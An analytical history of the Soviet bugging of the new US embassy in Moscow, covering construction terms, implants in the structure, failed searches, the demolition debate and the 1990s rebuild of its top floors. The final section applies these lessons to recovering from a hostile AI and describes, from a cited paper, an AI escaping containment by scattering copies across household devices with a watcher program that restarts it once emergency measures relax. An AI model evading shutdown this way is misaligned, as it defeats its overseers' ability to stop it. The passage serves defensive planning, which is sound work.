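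The argument for replacement was weakest in Brasilia. Investigators suspected a guard there of spying, and he was living with a Russian woman he had met in Moscow. That was a good reason to question him and inspect the equipment, but it was much weaker evidence of tampering than Bracy's statement had seemed to be in Moscow.

Ambassador Hartman had sent a cable arguing that fears about the embassy's security were exaggerated. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that the cable particularly disturbed Vice President George Bush. Hartman was probably closer to the truth about the alleged break-in than most officials in Washington. But he had also played down the typewriter bugs, which were real, so they had little reason to trust his judgment about the break-in.

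## The new embassy building and implants in its structure

In the spring of 1987, while staff in the old chancery wrote on slates, the new office building stood unfinished nearby with Soviet listening devices in its concrete and steel. This was a structural penetration: the implants were part of the building, not of the equipment inside it. The old chancery had been a milder case because engineers could open its walls, remove the microphones and repair the plaster, whereas some of the new building's devices were inside load-bearing columns and beams.

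### How a bugged building differs from a bugged machine

NSA could ship a suspect typewriter to Fort Meade, replace it with a new one, and take the old one apart beside a clean one of the same model. These methods do not work for an eight-story building because it cannot be sent to a laboratory, the embassy has no spare, and there is no clean copy for comparison. Taking the building apart to search it also damages it.

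Implants in a building can also compromise clean equipment brought in later. Even if couriers delivered a typewriter in a sealed bag, a sensor under the office floor might pick up the sound of the keys, stray signals from the machine and the typist's conversation, and replacing the typewriter would not prevent this.

The implants could also have been useful for a very long time. Hyde (1990) points out in *Embassy Moscow* that the United States had an 85-year lease on the site. The microphones in the Leningrad consulate had apparently lasted for decades.

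Structural implants have weaknesses too. They are farther from their target than a sensor inside a typewriter, and a microphone in a beam cannot pick up what someone writes silently by hand. They also become useless once the staff move out.

### Terms agreed during détente

The 1969 agreement on sites gave the two governments 120 days to settle the terms of construction. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they took more than three years, partly because they disagreed about how much control the host country should have over the contractors.

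The deal came in 1972, during détente. In his ADST interview, Hartman says that Walter Stoessel, the State Department's senior official for Europe, objected to letting the Soviets prefabricate parts of the building off site. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained to Kissinger that the department was being difficult about an agreement that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted to sign on his coming visit. Kissinger ordered the department to sign, and Stoessel did so under protest. Hartman took over Stoessel's job in 1973, so he may have heard this secondhand. Newsweek's *The Battle of the Bugs* (1987) reports that Kissinger said in an April 1987 television interview that he could not recall the details.

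Hyde found three arguments in the State Department's internal papers for using Soviet labor. If Americans built the Moscow embassy, the Soviets could insist on using their own workers in Washington, and those workers might spy. Soviet workers might also be cheaper, and the Soviets had built all the other foreign embassies in Moscow.

The first argument had some merit, but the department gave much less thought to what Soviet workers might do to its own building. The third argument was weak because those other embassies might have been full of bugs too. Hyde thinks their governments were making the same mistake.

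Prefabrication also had innocent explanations. Newsweek says it was common practice in the Soviet Union, and former intelligence officials in *Embassy Security* (Engelberg, 1987) attribute it to American spending limits. The Soviet contractor could therefore ask for it without revealing a plan to plant bugs.

Accounts differ on whether Americans could have inspected the factory. Officials quoted in NZPA-AFP's *New Moscow compound riddled with 'bugs'* said it was closed to American inspection. If so, the United States had bargained away the most useful check available to it. Newsweek says only that American counterintelligence staff did not inspect the factory, so in its version the United States never tried.

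The United States then gave up much of its power to insist on better terms. The two projects were supposed to advance together, but in March 1977 the State Department let the Soviets start building in Washington, two years before it had a construction contract in Moscow. Soviet diplomats soon moved into their new apartments. Kessler (1987) reports in *The Secrets of Mount Alto* that the Americans got some extra apartments, a warehouse and a recreational area in return for the early start. This left Washington with less to withhold when the Moscow contractor later caused trouble.

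### Two building sites compared

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two countries' practices. The Soviet embassy was under construction on Mount Alto, a hill in northwest Washington. In Moscow, Seabees, members of the US Navy's construction force, watched the Soviet laborers.

| | Soviet practice in Washington | American practice in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprints | Changed without warning during bidding; rooms marked only as "office area" | Named nearly every office, which showed the Soviets where the sensitive ones would be |
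| Concrete | Poured on site only | Precast by the Soviets off site, with no American supervision |
| Materials | Inspected before use; inspectors often stopped work if they had questions | Inspected less strictly; managers would not slow construction for security |
| Supervision | About 30 people for an average of 100 American workers | 20 to 30 Seabees for 600 to 800 Soviet workers |
| Daily control | A fixed work schedule and strict badge checks | No effective system |
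| Perimeter and cameras | Tight perimeter, with many cameras inside and outside the buildings | Sensors and closed-circuit television, which "mishaps" soon disabled |

On these figures, each Soviet supervisor watched three or four workers, while each Seabee watched 20 to 40. Hyde adds that the 1979 contract allowed the State Department only nine supervisors on site, and that there were sometimes as few as five. He is probably counting construction managers separately from the Seabees.

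Kessler's figures for Washington are less impressive. He says eight Soviets observed 200 to 300 men on the site, or about one observer for every 25 to 38 workers. He and the committee may have counted different jobs or different stages of the project. If Kessler is right, the Soviets' advantage came less from the number of observers than from their control over what entered the site.

The Soviets controlled building materials very strictly and wanted at least a day's notice of every delivery. An interpreter once had to persuade them that bags marked "mortar" held the "cement" they were expecting. They spent an extra $50,000 to X-ray the structural steel and $180,000 to have windows and door frames taken apart and reassembled. They also paid for solid marble two inches thick instead of the usual thin slabs glued to a backing, because the glue could hide a bug.

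The Soviets had good reason to worry about American bugs. Kessler says their inspections became this thorough after they found a bug in a toilet partition delivered to the site. According to Newsweek, American intelligence agencies tried to plant bugs in the compound's apartments in 1979, and the Soviets protested formally the next year after finding some. *Cold War Bugging of Soviet Facilities* (Schneier, 2022) describes a file on American bugs found at Soviet sites in the United States, including some inside wooden beams, concrete bricks and a building's foundation. Hartman believed the Soviets had found every microphone the Americans put in the new embassy's bricks, but a list of discovered bugs cannot show how many the Soviets missed.

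American agencies were therefore hiding bugs in building materials in Washington while American managers accepted uninspected Soviet materials in Moscow. Hyde blames this partly on secrecy, since those who knew the latest bugging techniques did not share enough with those who had to defend against them.

The American managers in Moscow relaxed their inspections to protect the schedule, but they gained little because the Soviet contractor was already behind. GAO found that the contractor had too few skilled workers, delivered materials late and did not keep to the schedule. Kessler reports that the builders of Mount Alto finished in May 1985, on time and within half a percent of budget, despite all the inspections there.

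### What searchers reported in the structure

Public official statements establish that the bugging was extensive but give few details. The Senate committee said the Soviets had embedded surveillance devices throughout the structure, but kept the system's design classified. Hyde, who had access to secret briefings, wrote that searchers had found well-hidden devices even in the five lower floors, often inside structural parts. In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador what he said were the plans for the bugging, so no one now disputes that it took place.

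Much of the detail comes from anonymous officials. Those quoted by Gertz (1987), in *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'*, described microphones in the floor planks, devices wired inside bricks, and coaxial cables in the prefabricated columns. They also said that about 500 metal frames holding bricks to the outside of the building were electrically connected, and that steel beams could pick up slight vibrations from code machines and so reveal the messages.

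The claim about the beams is the least certain of these. The same article wrongly says the typewriter bugs worked from the noise of the characters striking the paper, and it dates their discovery to 1983 instead of 1984. It also says Soviet workers left the site in August 1982, three years before they did. Gertz's sources may have known what searchers had removed from the concrete but only guessed at how it worked.

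*The Art of High-Tech Snooping* reported other oddities, including cables that seemed to connect to nothing, unexplained cavities in the walls, and steel reinforcing rods arranged so that pillars could serve as antennas. One theory was that the Soviets beamed microwaves at the building and read the reflections, which voices inside would slightly alter. The Great Seal microphone, which the Soviets also controlled from outside, makes this plausible, but nobody has published proof that the new building worked this way.

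A 2012 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, based on congressional reports and State Department histories, gives the most specific list of the implants. Some devices were at the welds between steel I-beams. Soviet workers had altered lengths of reinforcing bar to serve as transmitters. One wall contained a bow-tie-shaped power source that American inspectors called "batwing". The article does not say which document supports which item.

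According to the magazine, the workers had also thrown unconnected diodes, wrenches, pipes and other scrap into the concrete to confuse electronic scanners and metal detectors. In 1987 the diodes were still only suspected. Newsweek attributed the suspicion to Charles Taylor, an outside expert who had taught countersurveillance.

Nonlinear junction detectors react to any semiconductor, including a loose diode. The typewriter implant evaded these detectors, while the diodes in the new embassy building triggered too many detections.

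Suppose a section of wall contains one real device and 99 loose diodes, and the detector gives the same reading for all 100. Searchers who open the concrete at these spots in random order will make about 50 holes, on average, before they reach the device, and they still won't know whether it was the only one.

Some of the scrap may have been there by accident. Hartman recalled that a couple of suspicious objects turned out to be old cigarette packages that had fallen into the cement. Searchers had to investigate the results of poor workmanship as well as deliberate decoys.

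The best-known descriptions of the building are the least informative. Time's *Crawling with Bugs* quotes Representative Dick Armey, who called the building an "eight-story microphone plugged into the Politburo". Armey was making a joke during a scandal, not describing how any device worked.

### Letting the bugs in and removing them later

American officials had expected the Soviets to bug the building and planned to find the devices and remove or disable them after taking control of it. A senior State Department official told Newsweek that officials had assumed they "could rectify whatever the Soviets had done" and that this assumption may have been too optimistic.

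The plan depended on the belief that American technology was better. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary whom Shultz asked to study the building, told senators in June 1987 that the Soviets had once been far enough behind for Americans to detect and neutralize their bugs. The builders had assumed this was still true.

Hartman remembered a second assumption, that the embassy could protect itself by building secure rooms inside the finished shell. American workers were to build the sensitive parts. He said nobody considered that the rooms themselves might be compromised.

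Searchers had needed luck or a tip to find the Great Seal microphone and the 1964 network, so they had little basis for expecting to find every bug in a new building.

Warnings about the new building began almost as soon as construction did. Robert Lamb of the State Department told a House subcommittee in April 1987 that the United States had known of the bugging as far back as 1979. *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged* (The Press, 1987) reports his testimony that construction supervisors had passed on information about bugs as they came in. But Lamb also admitted that the supervisors had no security clearances until the end of 1986, more than a year after work stopped, so it would have been hard to tell them officially what to look for.

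A much more detailed warning came in 1980 from Victor Sheymov, a KGB defector. Hyde says that Sheymov repeatedly urged the Americans to stop work, only six months after it had begun on the foundation. Sheymov described three rounds of bugging:

1. The Soviets would embed devices in the precast concrete and the steel beams.
2. They would tunnel to the foundation. The building's design would then let them send listening and video devices up to the top floor whenever they chose, even after the walls were finished.
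3. They would put more devices in furniture and equipment as opportunities arose.

The second round would have defeated a single large search, because the Soviets could have sent in new devices a year after searchers had cleared every one from the building. The third resembles what the KGB was already doing to the typewriters.

Sheymov did not speak publicly until 1990, so he gave his published account with hindsight. But Hyde says the government considered him credible at the time, and the later finds in the concrete and steel matched his description.

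The Americans could have acted on Sheymov's warning without abandoning the project. A defector can be mistaken or lie, and the KGB might have wanted to delay the embassy with a false alarm, but the Americans could have stopped accepting precast parts until they had inspected some, or insisted on pouring the concrete on site, as the Soviets did in Washington. The Soviets spent $230,000 on checking steel, windows and door frames, about a third of one percent of the American chancery's $65 million budget. Inspecting concrete would have cost more, and Moscow might have refused to change the terms, but a refusal would have been useful evidence.

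American investigators first independently confirmed Sheymov's warning in 1982. Officials cited by Gertz say special imaging equipment detected the devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine also links NSA's 1982 visit to the new building, but the team reported broken locks and alarms, which suggests it was inspecting the old one.

Construction went on for three more years. In 1983 the American team began to X-ray the concrete, and all the Soviet laborers walked off the job, saying the X-rays endangered their health. The two sides settled the dispute and work continued. Hyde says it took until 1985 for the Americans to run tests persuasive enough to bring a decision to stop construction.

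On August 17, 1985, when the office building was about 65 percent complete, the acting project director told the Soviet contractor to suspend work. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy* says the security compromise was so serious that officials doubted the finished building could serve its purpose.

The Americans began the full search only after the Soviet workers had left, so they had to search a complete concrete shell instead of separate parts. Technicians worked around the clock, and in silence because they assumed some bugs were active. The building was often unheated, and they sometimes worked in the dark during power failures. According to Gertz's officials, the technicians obtained their first hard evidence late in 1986, when they removed several bugs from columns and floor planks. Newsweek reports that a team had already detected a huge array of microphones in 1985. Both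 accounts may be right, since detecting a device inside concrete is easier than removing it.

### Why finding devices did not make the building safe

Schlesinger's investigation found that the United States did not yet understand the bugging technology or the strategy behind it. Technicians could find individual parts without knowing what the whole system did. If they pulled out a cable, they might not have known whether they had disabled a sensor, cut off a spare or removed a decoy.

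He told senators that the Soviets had caught up with the United States in bugging technology and were ahead in some areas. Newsweek instead reports that the technology was not new, but that its scale and skillful installation stunned American experts. Hyde similarly says that some of the greatest Soviet advances were in hiding devices, which was easier because the Soviets made the components and supplied the labor. If so, the Americans could have been right about their lead in electronics and still wrong to think they could clear the building, since even an old microphone works if nobody can find it.

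Redundancy made the search harder still, because an eavesdropper could keep listening if even one sensor system survived. Sheymov said the KGB planned several overlapping systems and sometimes transcribed the same conversation from two sensors to make sure it missed nothing.

Suppose a room has three listening systems, and searchers have a 90 percent chance of finding and disabling each one. Their chance of disabling all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If the embassy has ten such rooms, the chance that all ten are clean is about 4 percent. The odds are worse if one system works on a principle the searchers don't know about, because they may miss it in every room.

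Hyde also argues that a clever adversary might let searchers find a few bugs so that they think they have found them all. The engineer who discovered a second network of microphones in Warsaw had suspected such a trick. Hyde would expect the best-hidden devices to be on the top three floors, which the Americans had set aside for their most sensitive work and had labeled in the blueprints. He offers no evidence that the Soviets planted bugs for the Americans to find, but the possibility meant that even a successful search gave officials little reassurance.

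The building's structure limited how far the search could go. One of Gertz's officials said that many devices were in major load-bearing parts, and that tampering with them could weaken the whole structure. According to Hyde, by 1990 engineers were worried about the damage from earlier removals, and further work had become too slow and expensive.

The building had structural problems apart from the bugs. At Congress's request, the National Bureau of Standards inspected it and found the materials generally good, but said important deficiencies had to be corrected before anyone moved in. It estimated that the repairs would cost about $1.5 million if done in Washington, excluding any work on the bugs, but did not estimate the cost in Moscow.

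The find-and-neutralize plan had therefore failed. The searchers found a great deal, but they could not remove all of it or show that they had found everything. Officials had to decide whether to demolish the building, rebuild part of it or use it for unclassified work.

### Who ignored the warnings

State Department and intelligence officials blamed each other for letting construction continue. In one version, the department disregarded the intelligence agencies because it cared little about spying, wanted its new offices and did not want to reopen a painful negotiation. In the other, the agencies were so sure they could remove the bugs that they saw no need to stop. Hyde thinks it was probably both.

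There is good evidence that the intelligence agencies were overconfident. State Department officials had an interest in sharing the blame, but the Senate committee, which was hardly friendly to the department, also wrote that the agencies believed they could neutralize any bugs they found. Schlesinger described the same assumption. Department officials could tell themselves that they were leaving the danger to experts who had promised to deal with it later, rather than ignoring it.

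But the department also seems to have rejected advice. Charles Perkins, who served on a Moscow security advisory group from 1976 to 1981, said experts had recommended sophisticated measures for the new complex. He inferred from what happened to the building that American officials, whom he did not name, must have turned down most or all of these measures, probably because it was politically easier.

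The agencies did not press very hard either. Hyde says the FBI often recorded its objections to diplomatic arrangements but seldom fought for them, because it was a small player in foreign policy and did not want to seem obstructive. Faurer, NSA's former director, told Engelberg that "you ought to keep screaming until someone hears", but that his agency had eventually toned down its complaints about the embassy's security.

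Distrust between the State Department and NSA made cooperation harder. A senior intelligence official told The Wall Street Journal that the department would rather risk the KGB reading its messages than let NSA read them. The official was mocking a rival agency, but NSA had avoided telling the department about Gunman out of similar distrust.

Hartman says that when he became ambassador in 1981, nobody in Washington was bringing the builders and the intelligence agencies together. He went around to the FBI and the CIA himself until they formed a committee. By then Sheymov had given his warning, and the Soviet contractor was still supplying the concrete.

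## Demolish, rebuild in part or accept the bugs

In the spring of 1987, experts wanted another two to five years just to learn whether they could neutralize the devices in the new office building, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spying. Panel*. Senator William Cohen, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not want to wait that long "to find out it is just one giant antenna". The government did not decide what to do with the building until 1994.

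### The options and their prices

Hyde listed the main options and their estimated costs in October 1990.

| Option | Estimate | Place for secret work |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | The new top floors |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | The new top floors |
| Tear down the building and rebuild on the same foundation | $270 million | Anywhere in the new building |
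| Finish the building for unclassified work and add a secure annex | $320–350 million | The annex |
| Finish the building and live with the old sensors | None given | Secure rooms elsewhere |

Accepting the bugs would have been far cheaper than demolishing the building or rebuilding part of it. One Senate committee's plan set aside $35 million to $40 million to finish the building for unclassified work, close to the $42 million left from the chancery's original $65 million budget.

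The three rebuilding plans were close in price. Replacing three floors would have cost $202 million, replacing five $225 million, and replacing everything above the basement $270 million. GAO found that most of the $270 million was for security-related items, which any rebuilding in Moscow would have needed, so replacing fewer floors would not have cut the cost proportionally.

None of these figures was reliable. In September 1987 officials put the cost of replacing the top five floors at $87 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Floors of U.S. Embassy May Be Rebuilt*. Three years later the estimate was more than two and a half times as high. GAO warned that even the $270 million figure might be too low because nobody had completed a design and the schedule had slipped. It calculated that delays and higher inflation forecasts had added about $13 million.

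### The case for tearing it all down

The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 15 to 0 for a report whose first recommendation was to demolish the building. The committee argued that the Soviets had thoroughly compromised the structure, and that there would always be significant doubt about whether Americans could work securely inside it. It concluded that only total demolition offered any assurance, and no witness at its hearings had confidence in a lesser remedy.

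The government had already spent $23 million on the chancery. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that this made demolition controversial but argued that keeping the building would require more large expenditures "to no foreseeable gain". The committee was right not to count the $23 million against demolition, because that money was gone whatever the government chose. But it went too far in saying there was nothing to gain, because staff could still issue visas in a bugged building, even if they couldn't do secret work there.

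Supporters of demolition therefore also had to argue that even the embassy's unclassified work was worth protecting. Critics pointed out that no American embassy was secure throughout. Hyde replied that this reflected badly on the other embassies, and that the Moscow embassy faced a more dangerous intelligence service.

He also thought people underestimated what the KGB could learn from ordinary office talk. It could use schedules and personnel records to work out where to look for classified activity, and quarrels and complaints to identify employees unhappy enough to recruit. A single recruit could do enormous damage. He did not believe that staff could keep every hint of secret business inside a few cramped, uninviting rooms.

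Hyde's own evidence weakens this argument. He assumed that the Soviets had also bugged the staff's new apartments, which nobody planned to clear of bugs, so the KGB would still have heard about many of the quarrels and money troubles there. Offices without bugs would have kept it from hearing careless talk about work, but would have hidden employees' private troubles only to the extent that they discussed them at the office and not at home.

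Protecting the lower floors meant replacing all eight floors instead of five, at an extra cost of $45 million, or about $3.7 million a year over 50 years at 8 percent interest. Whether this was worth the money depended mostly on how often the KGB would have recruited someone or learned a secret because of what it heard on those floors. Nobody could estimate that with much confidence.

Even the full rebuilding plan kept the Soviet-built foundation and basement. Critics feared that these were bugged, and Sheymov's warning about tunnels to the foundation gave them good reason. The administration answered that it could keep the risk small and that the Soviets might penetrate a new foundation too. This was a good answer to anyone who wanted to start again on another site, but it also weakened the case for paying more to replace all eight floors, because every plan that used the existing site would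 have kept some Soviet concrete.

Demolition would let technicians study the bugs, whether or not the new building proved secure. The staff apartments were too close to use explosives, so crews would have to take the structure apart piece by piece, at a cost of about $10 million, and technicians could examine the bugs as they went. They had been afraid to cut into load-bearing columns, but they could cut freely into a column that was coming down anyway.

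Hyde expected the lessons to help other governments too, since the Soviets had insisted on similar construction terms for other embassies. He recalled that in 1940 the British complained that secrets they shared were leaking through the American embassy in Moscow, and threatened to share less. An ally's bugged embassy could expose American secrets in the same way.

Most of these lessons could have been learned without demolishing the whole building. If the best-hidden devices were on the top three floors, as Hyde expected, removing only those floors would have uncovered them.

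### Schlesinger's case for replacing the top

James Schlesinger spent five months studying the building in 1987. He recommended demolishing only the top three of its eight floors and replacing them with modular steel. Air & Space Forces Magazine says he also suggested that an annex could house the most sensitive work.

This plan made sense only if secret work could fit into part of the building, Americans could build that part from materials they controlled, and the bugs below could not pick up what happened above.

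The first was reasonable, since much of an embassy's work is public. Steel modules helped with the second, because workers could make and inspect them outside the Soviet Union. The third was doubtful, because sound and vibration travel through a building's frame and the Americans still did not understand how the Soviet system worked. They could not be sure what a sensor in a fifth-floor column might detect on the sixth floor. An annex would have reduced this risk by housing the most secret work in a separate structure.

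The intelligence agencies were open to partial reconstruction as a compromise. The CIA's *NSPG Meeting Re* (1987) contains the director of central intelligence's talking points for President Reagan. In them, the director argued that the government had to "dismantle and reconstruct significant portions of the building", though complete replacement would be ideal if time and money were no constraint. He also wanted technicians to keep studying the Soviet devices and warned that a secure building would require unprecedented Soviet cooperation.

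His highest priority was the old chancery, where staff would have to work for years whatever happened to the new building next door. Representative Dan Mica called the old building a "firetrap". According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), officials told Congress in September that they would wait at least a year before deciding on the new building and meanwhile spend $20 million to $30 million on the old one.

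Reagan chose full demolition in October 1988, shortly before he left office. That December the leaders of the Senate committee wrote to Shultz that the government could and should build a secure embassy, but only with extraordinary spending and management. Boren (1988) complained in *Letter to George P. Shultz from David L. Boren* that the State Department had no senior organization to run the project. The department had not even decided how to transport and store building materials securely for renovating the old chancery, or where to house the workers.

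The new Bush administration studied the question again. Secretary of State James Baker settled on demolition in October 1989, and the White House agreed in December.

### Finishing the building for other uses

Some members of Congress thought it wasteful to destroy an eight-story building in a city short of space. Relations with Moscow were improving, and American agencies, businesses and cultural groups might want offices there. The embassy could put them in the bugged building and do its secret work in an annex or another new building.

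The administration answered that it had looked for tenants and found none, and that converting offices into apartments would cost far more than building new apartments. Public visitors would also come and go beside the most secret building on the compound. The Soviets added that the local utilities could not supply two large buildings, and that the United States would have to pay for any upgrade.

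Another objection to a separate building was the time it would take. The State Department expected to rebuild on the existing site in about five and a half years. A separate building would need more land, soil tests and a new foundation, which would add at least two or three years, and some officials privately guessed five or more. The Soviet Union was decentralizing, so the Americans might have had to negotiate with the city of Moscow and even the local borough. More than a dozen sessions with the central government had produced little.

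These were the administration's arguments for the plan it already preferred. GAO reported the department's reasons for rejecting the alternatives but did not independently evaluate the security requirements behind those reasons. The argument about land is still convincing, because the two governments had taken more than three years to agree on terms for a site they had both accepted.

### Old bugs or new ones

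Another argument for keeping the building was that the Americans might be better off with its old Soviet sensors, which supposedly dated from the early 1970s. A new building would give the KGB both a reason and an opportunity to install better ones.

Hyde replied that an old microphone is as good as a new one if it still works, and that the United States would not again let the Soviets make the parts and supply the workers. He conceded that nobody could promise that a new building would have no bugs or stay free of them forever, but he saw a large difference between a building that might contain a bug and one with bugs throughout its frame.

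The argument for living with old bugs also assumed that staff could work around them, which requires knowing where each microphone is and what it picks up. The Americans did not understand the Soviet system well enough to write sensible rules about what to say in which room. The sensors may not have been very old, since construction began only in 1979.

### Deadlock in Congress

The administration asked for $270 million for fiscal year 1991, and Congress refused. According to Hyde, almost every committee involved in the dispute had a different plan.

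The Senate Appropriations Committee supported demolition, but the House Appropriations Committee opposed it. Representative Neal Smith led the opposition, objecting to paying so much on top of the overruns from the first attempt. By March 1987 Congress had already appropriated $192 million for the embassy complex, and GAO found that 80 changes to the American firms' contracts had raised their price by about $10.9 million. After these overruns, it was reasonable to doubt that the State Department would keep to its new budget.

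The House committee's conduct is harder to defend. It asked for an independent study, then balked when the study supported the administration. It also objected to the cost of the demolition plan, but until August 1990 it blocked the detailed engineering and cost studies needed to determine that cost. Some members said that safe and attractive offices for the staff now mattered most. Hyde thought this was the same attitude that had led to the bugged building.

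The committees that had to authorize the spending also disagreed. House Foreign Affairs overruled its own subcommittee, which favored demolition, and authorized $300 million, intending to finish the building for unclassified work. Senate Foreign Relations voted 16 to 0 against demolition and authorized only $50 million, of which $10 million to $15 million would pay for secure rooms in the old chancery and elsewhere on the compound. Both bills died. When Senate appropriators tried to release $10 million to begin tearing down the building, Senators Claiborne Pell and Daniel Patrick Moynihan said their committee would never approve it.

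The question of who would pay made the dispute worse. The State Department was willing to take the whole $270 million from its own strained budget because it feared that intelligence agencies would demand a say in embassy security if they paid part of the cost. It was already boycotting a new office at the CIA that the government had set up to check security standards.

While the government delayed a decision, embassy staff kept working in the old chancery, which was crowded and insecure. The embassy had spent $35 million renovating it, but cost overruns had reduced the share meant for counterintelligence. As space ran out, staff turned a bowling alley into a communications center and half the parking garage into offices. In effect, the government had for several years chosen an option that was not on Hyde's list, which was to leave the new building empty and stay in the old one.

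### Bakatin's file

In December 1991 Ambassador Robert Strauss paid what he thought was a courtesy call on Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB. Bakatin opened his safe and took out a thick file and a small case full of electronic devices. He said they were the plans for bugging the new embassy and the instruments the KGB had used, and offered them to Washington with "no strings attached". He hoped the Americans could now finish the building and move in.

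Strauss believed Bakatin meant well but said he still could not use the building, because people would think the KGB had told him about three-fourths of the bugs and kept the rest secret.

Technicians could take the file to the building and check whether each device was where the plans showed it, but that would prove only that the KGB had told the truth about the devices it listed. A complete list and one with a quarter of the devices missing would both pass this test. The only sure way to tell them apart was to find an unlisted device, and the Americans needed the KGB's plans because their own searches were not good enough to rely on.

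The technicians had one somewhat better test, which was to check whether the KGB's list included the devices they had already found on their own. If the KGB had left out a quarter of its devices at random, the chance that ten earlier finds would all be on the list is 0.75^10, or about 6 percent. Ten matches out of ten would then have been good evidence that the list was complete.

But the KGB would hardly have chosen at random which devices to leave off its list. It would have left off the best hidden, which the Americans were least likely to have found. It may also have known which devices they had found, because those would have stopped working. A dishonest list could easily have included every device the Americans had found.

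Bakatin could also have honestly believed the file was complete and been wrong. He had run the KGB for only about three months, as an outsider with orders to break it up, and he depended on subordinates for the file. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet hardliners accused him of treason for handing it over. Their accusation suggests that the file contained something of value, but it isn't evidence that the file was complete.

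The KGB's plans could still be useful to people who did not trust them. They showed technicians where to look, might have explained parts of the system that had puzzled them, and could have helped them search other buildings. The plans could help in these ways even if they were incomplete, but then a room could not be assumed clean just because they showed nothing in it.

The US government does not appear to have published a technical assessment of the file. Hartman, who had left Moscow four years before the handover, told ADST that he did not know whether the plans revealed everything. He doubted that American intelligence had ever worked out exactly how the system was supposed to function. He was a diplomat, not a technician, but if he was right, American intelligence still did not fully understand the system eight years after the handover.

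### What the Americans built

The Soviet Union broke up within weeks of the handover. In June 1992 the new Russian government agreed to let the Americans finish the building to their own design, with American materials and a largely American workforce. The United States had some leverage because the 1972 agreement required the two countries to occupy their new chanceries at the same time, and Washington had kept the Soviets from fully occupying theirs.

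Congress appropriated $240 million over two years but did not let the State Department spend it until Congress had approved a detailed plan, which it did in October 1994. By then the department, short of space and money, had come to accept Schlesinger's idea. Officials called the project "Top Hat".

Crews began taking the building apart in January 1997. They removed the top three floors, down to the sixth-floor slab, and built four new floors and a penthouse in their place. They also repaired and finished the rest. The lower floors were for the public and less sensitive work, and the new ones were for secret work. U.S. Embassy Moscow's *American Embassy Moscow* describes the fifth floor as a transition to the controlled access area above.

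The architects and builders all had top secret clearances. The main contractor, a joint venture of three American firms, had no public telephone number and made its workers sign secrecy oaths. Armed American guards escorted building materials, furniture and equipment into Russia from Finland.

The building opened in May 2000, nearly fifteen years after work had stopped, and was roughly what Schlesinger had recommended in 1987. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the cost at more than $370 million but does not break it down, so the figure may include money from the first attempt. The $240 million for Top Hat was about a fifth more than the 1990 estimate for replacing three floors, and less than the estimate for replacing them all.

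### A trusted zone inside an untrusted shell

The design made the upper floors a trusted zone inside an untrusted shell. A trusted zone is a space that its owners have built or cleared under their own control and reserve for sensitive work. They assume an adversary may be listening in the surrounding shell and do not try to remove bugs from it.

The embassy had tried a small trusted zone before, the bubble in the old chancery. The 1972 construction agreement also provided for one by letting Americans finish the inside of the top four floors, including the walls and ceilings, with their own workers and materials. But the Soviets were to build the structure of those floors, including the columns and beams. Top Hat extended the trusted zone to include the structure.

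The new floors still stood on Soviet columns and a Soviet foundation. If the builders kept the sixth-floor slab, the lowest secure floor also rested on Soviet concrete, which would explain why they wanted a transition floor beneath it. That floor separated the secret offices from the space that the public used. The government has not disclosed the details that determined how well it blocked sound, vibration and stray signals.

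Everything that crossed the zone's boundary was another possible weakness. Pipes and cables had to pass through the lower floors, and so did every employee and new machine. A bugged typewriter would have been as dangerous on a clean floor as in the old chancery. The embassy therefore had to maintain the same custody of equipment as before for as long as it used the zone.

It also depended on staff being trustworthy and keeping secret conversations upstairs, and Hyde thought the latter was more than anyone could expect of them. A security clearance is a judgment about someone's past and can't guarantee how they will behave later. The embassy had trusted Sergeant Lonetree too. In 1987 the CIA director had told Reagan that he agreed with Schlesinger that technical measures would work only in combination with physical security and careful selection of staff.

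The boundary also made the embassy less welcoming. Hartman told ADST that visitors had to pass three checkpoints to reach the ambassador. He said the ambassador no longer used the fine reception rooms downstairs because Russians did not want to go through the checkpoints. His interview is dated October 1999, months before the official opening, so he may have seen the building early or added the remark later.

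No public audit seems to have tested whether the upper floors stayed secure. Before anyone moved in, officials certified that the project met the legal requirements for construction security, and the State Department's under secretary for management declared it ready for use. The embassy's history does not identify the officials who certified it. The office that ran the project employed intelligence experts but reported to the same under secretary. In 1987 the Senate committee had wanted the director of central intelligence to certify new embassies before staff occupied them, which would have been a more independent check.

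ADST's introduction to Hartman's interview says the building was never usable as a fully functioning embassy. This conflicts with the embassy's account and probably describes the building before its reconstruction. There appear to have been no public reports of bugs on the new floors since 2000, but the bugs in the typewriters also went undetected for almost eight years.

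## Whether the Moscow methods would work after a compromise by a hostile AI

By 2000 the Moscow embassy had space for secret work again. The Americans had brought in equipment from outside, guarded it on the way and rebuilt the floors that held the secret offices. Someone might argue that the same methods could restore computers after a hostile AI had tampered with them. Here, a hostile AI is one that acts against the people responsible for it, whether or not it has anything like human motives.

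This follows only if the new case resembles Moscow in several ways:

1. The defenders have a base that the adversary cannot reach, as NSA had at Fort Meade.
2. They have genuine equipment, and records of it from before the compromise.
3. The adversary needs people, physical access and time for each machine it alters.
4. The adversary cannot alter the defenders' inspection tools.
5. The implants listen but do not sabotage anything.
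6. Essential work can continue on paper.
7. The site is small enough to replace.

### Published plans for recovery

Plans for what to do after people lose control of an AI system are recent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) deals with warning signs. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies are working on ways to detect suspicious agents, stop them and shut down the resources they use. A powerful AI system runs on many computers, so unplugging one of them would not stop it.

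*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses a problem much like the embassy's, which is how to know that the adversary is gone. It distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from threat neutralization, which removes it. If officials reconnect the networks after containment alone, the AI may be able to operate freely again.

In his example, an AI could survive by splitting a copy of itself among many household devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. The program would restart the AI when officials seem to be relaxing their emergency measures. The scattered copy would run very slowly, but it would have information about why the first attempt failed.

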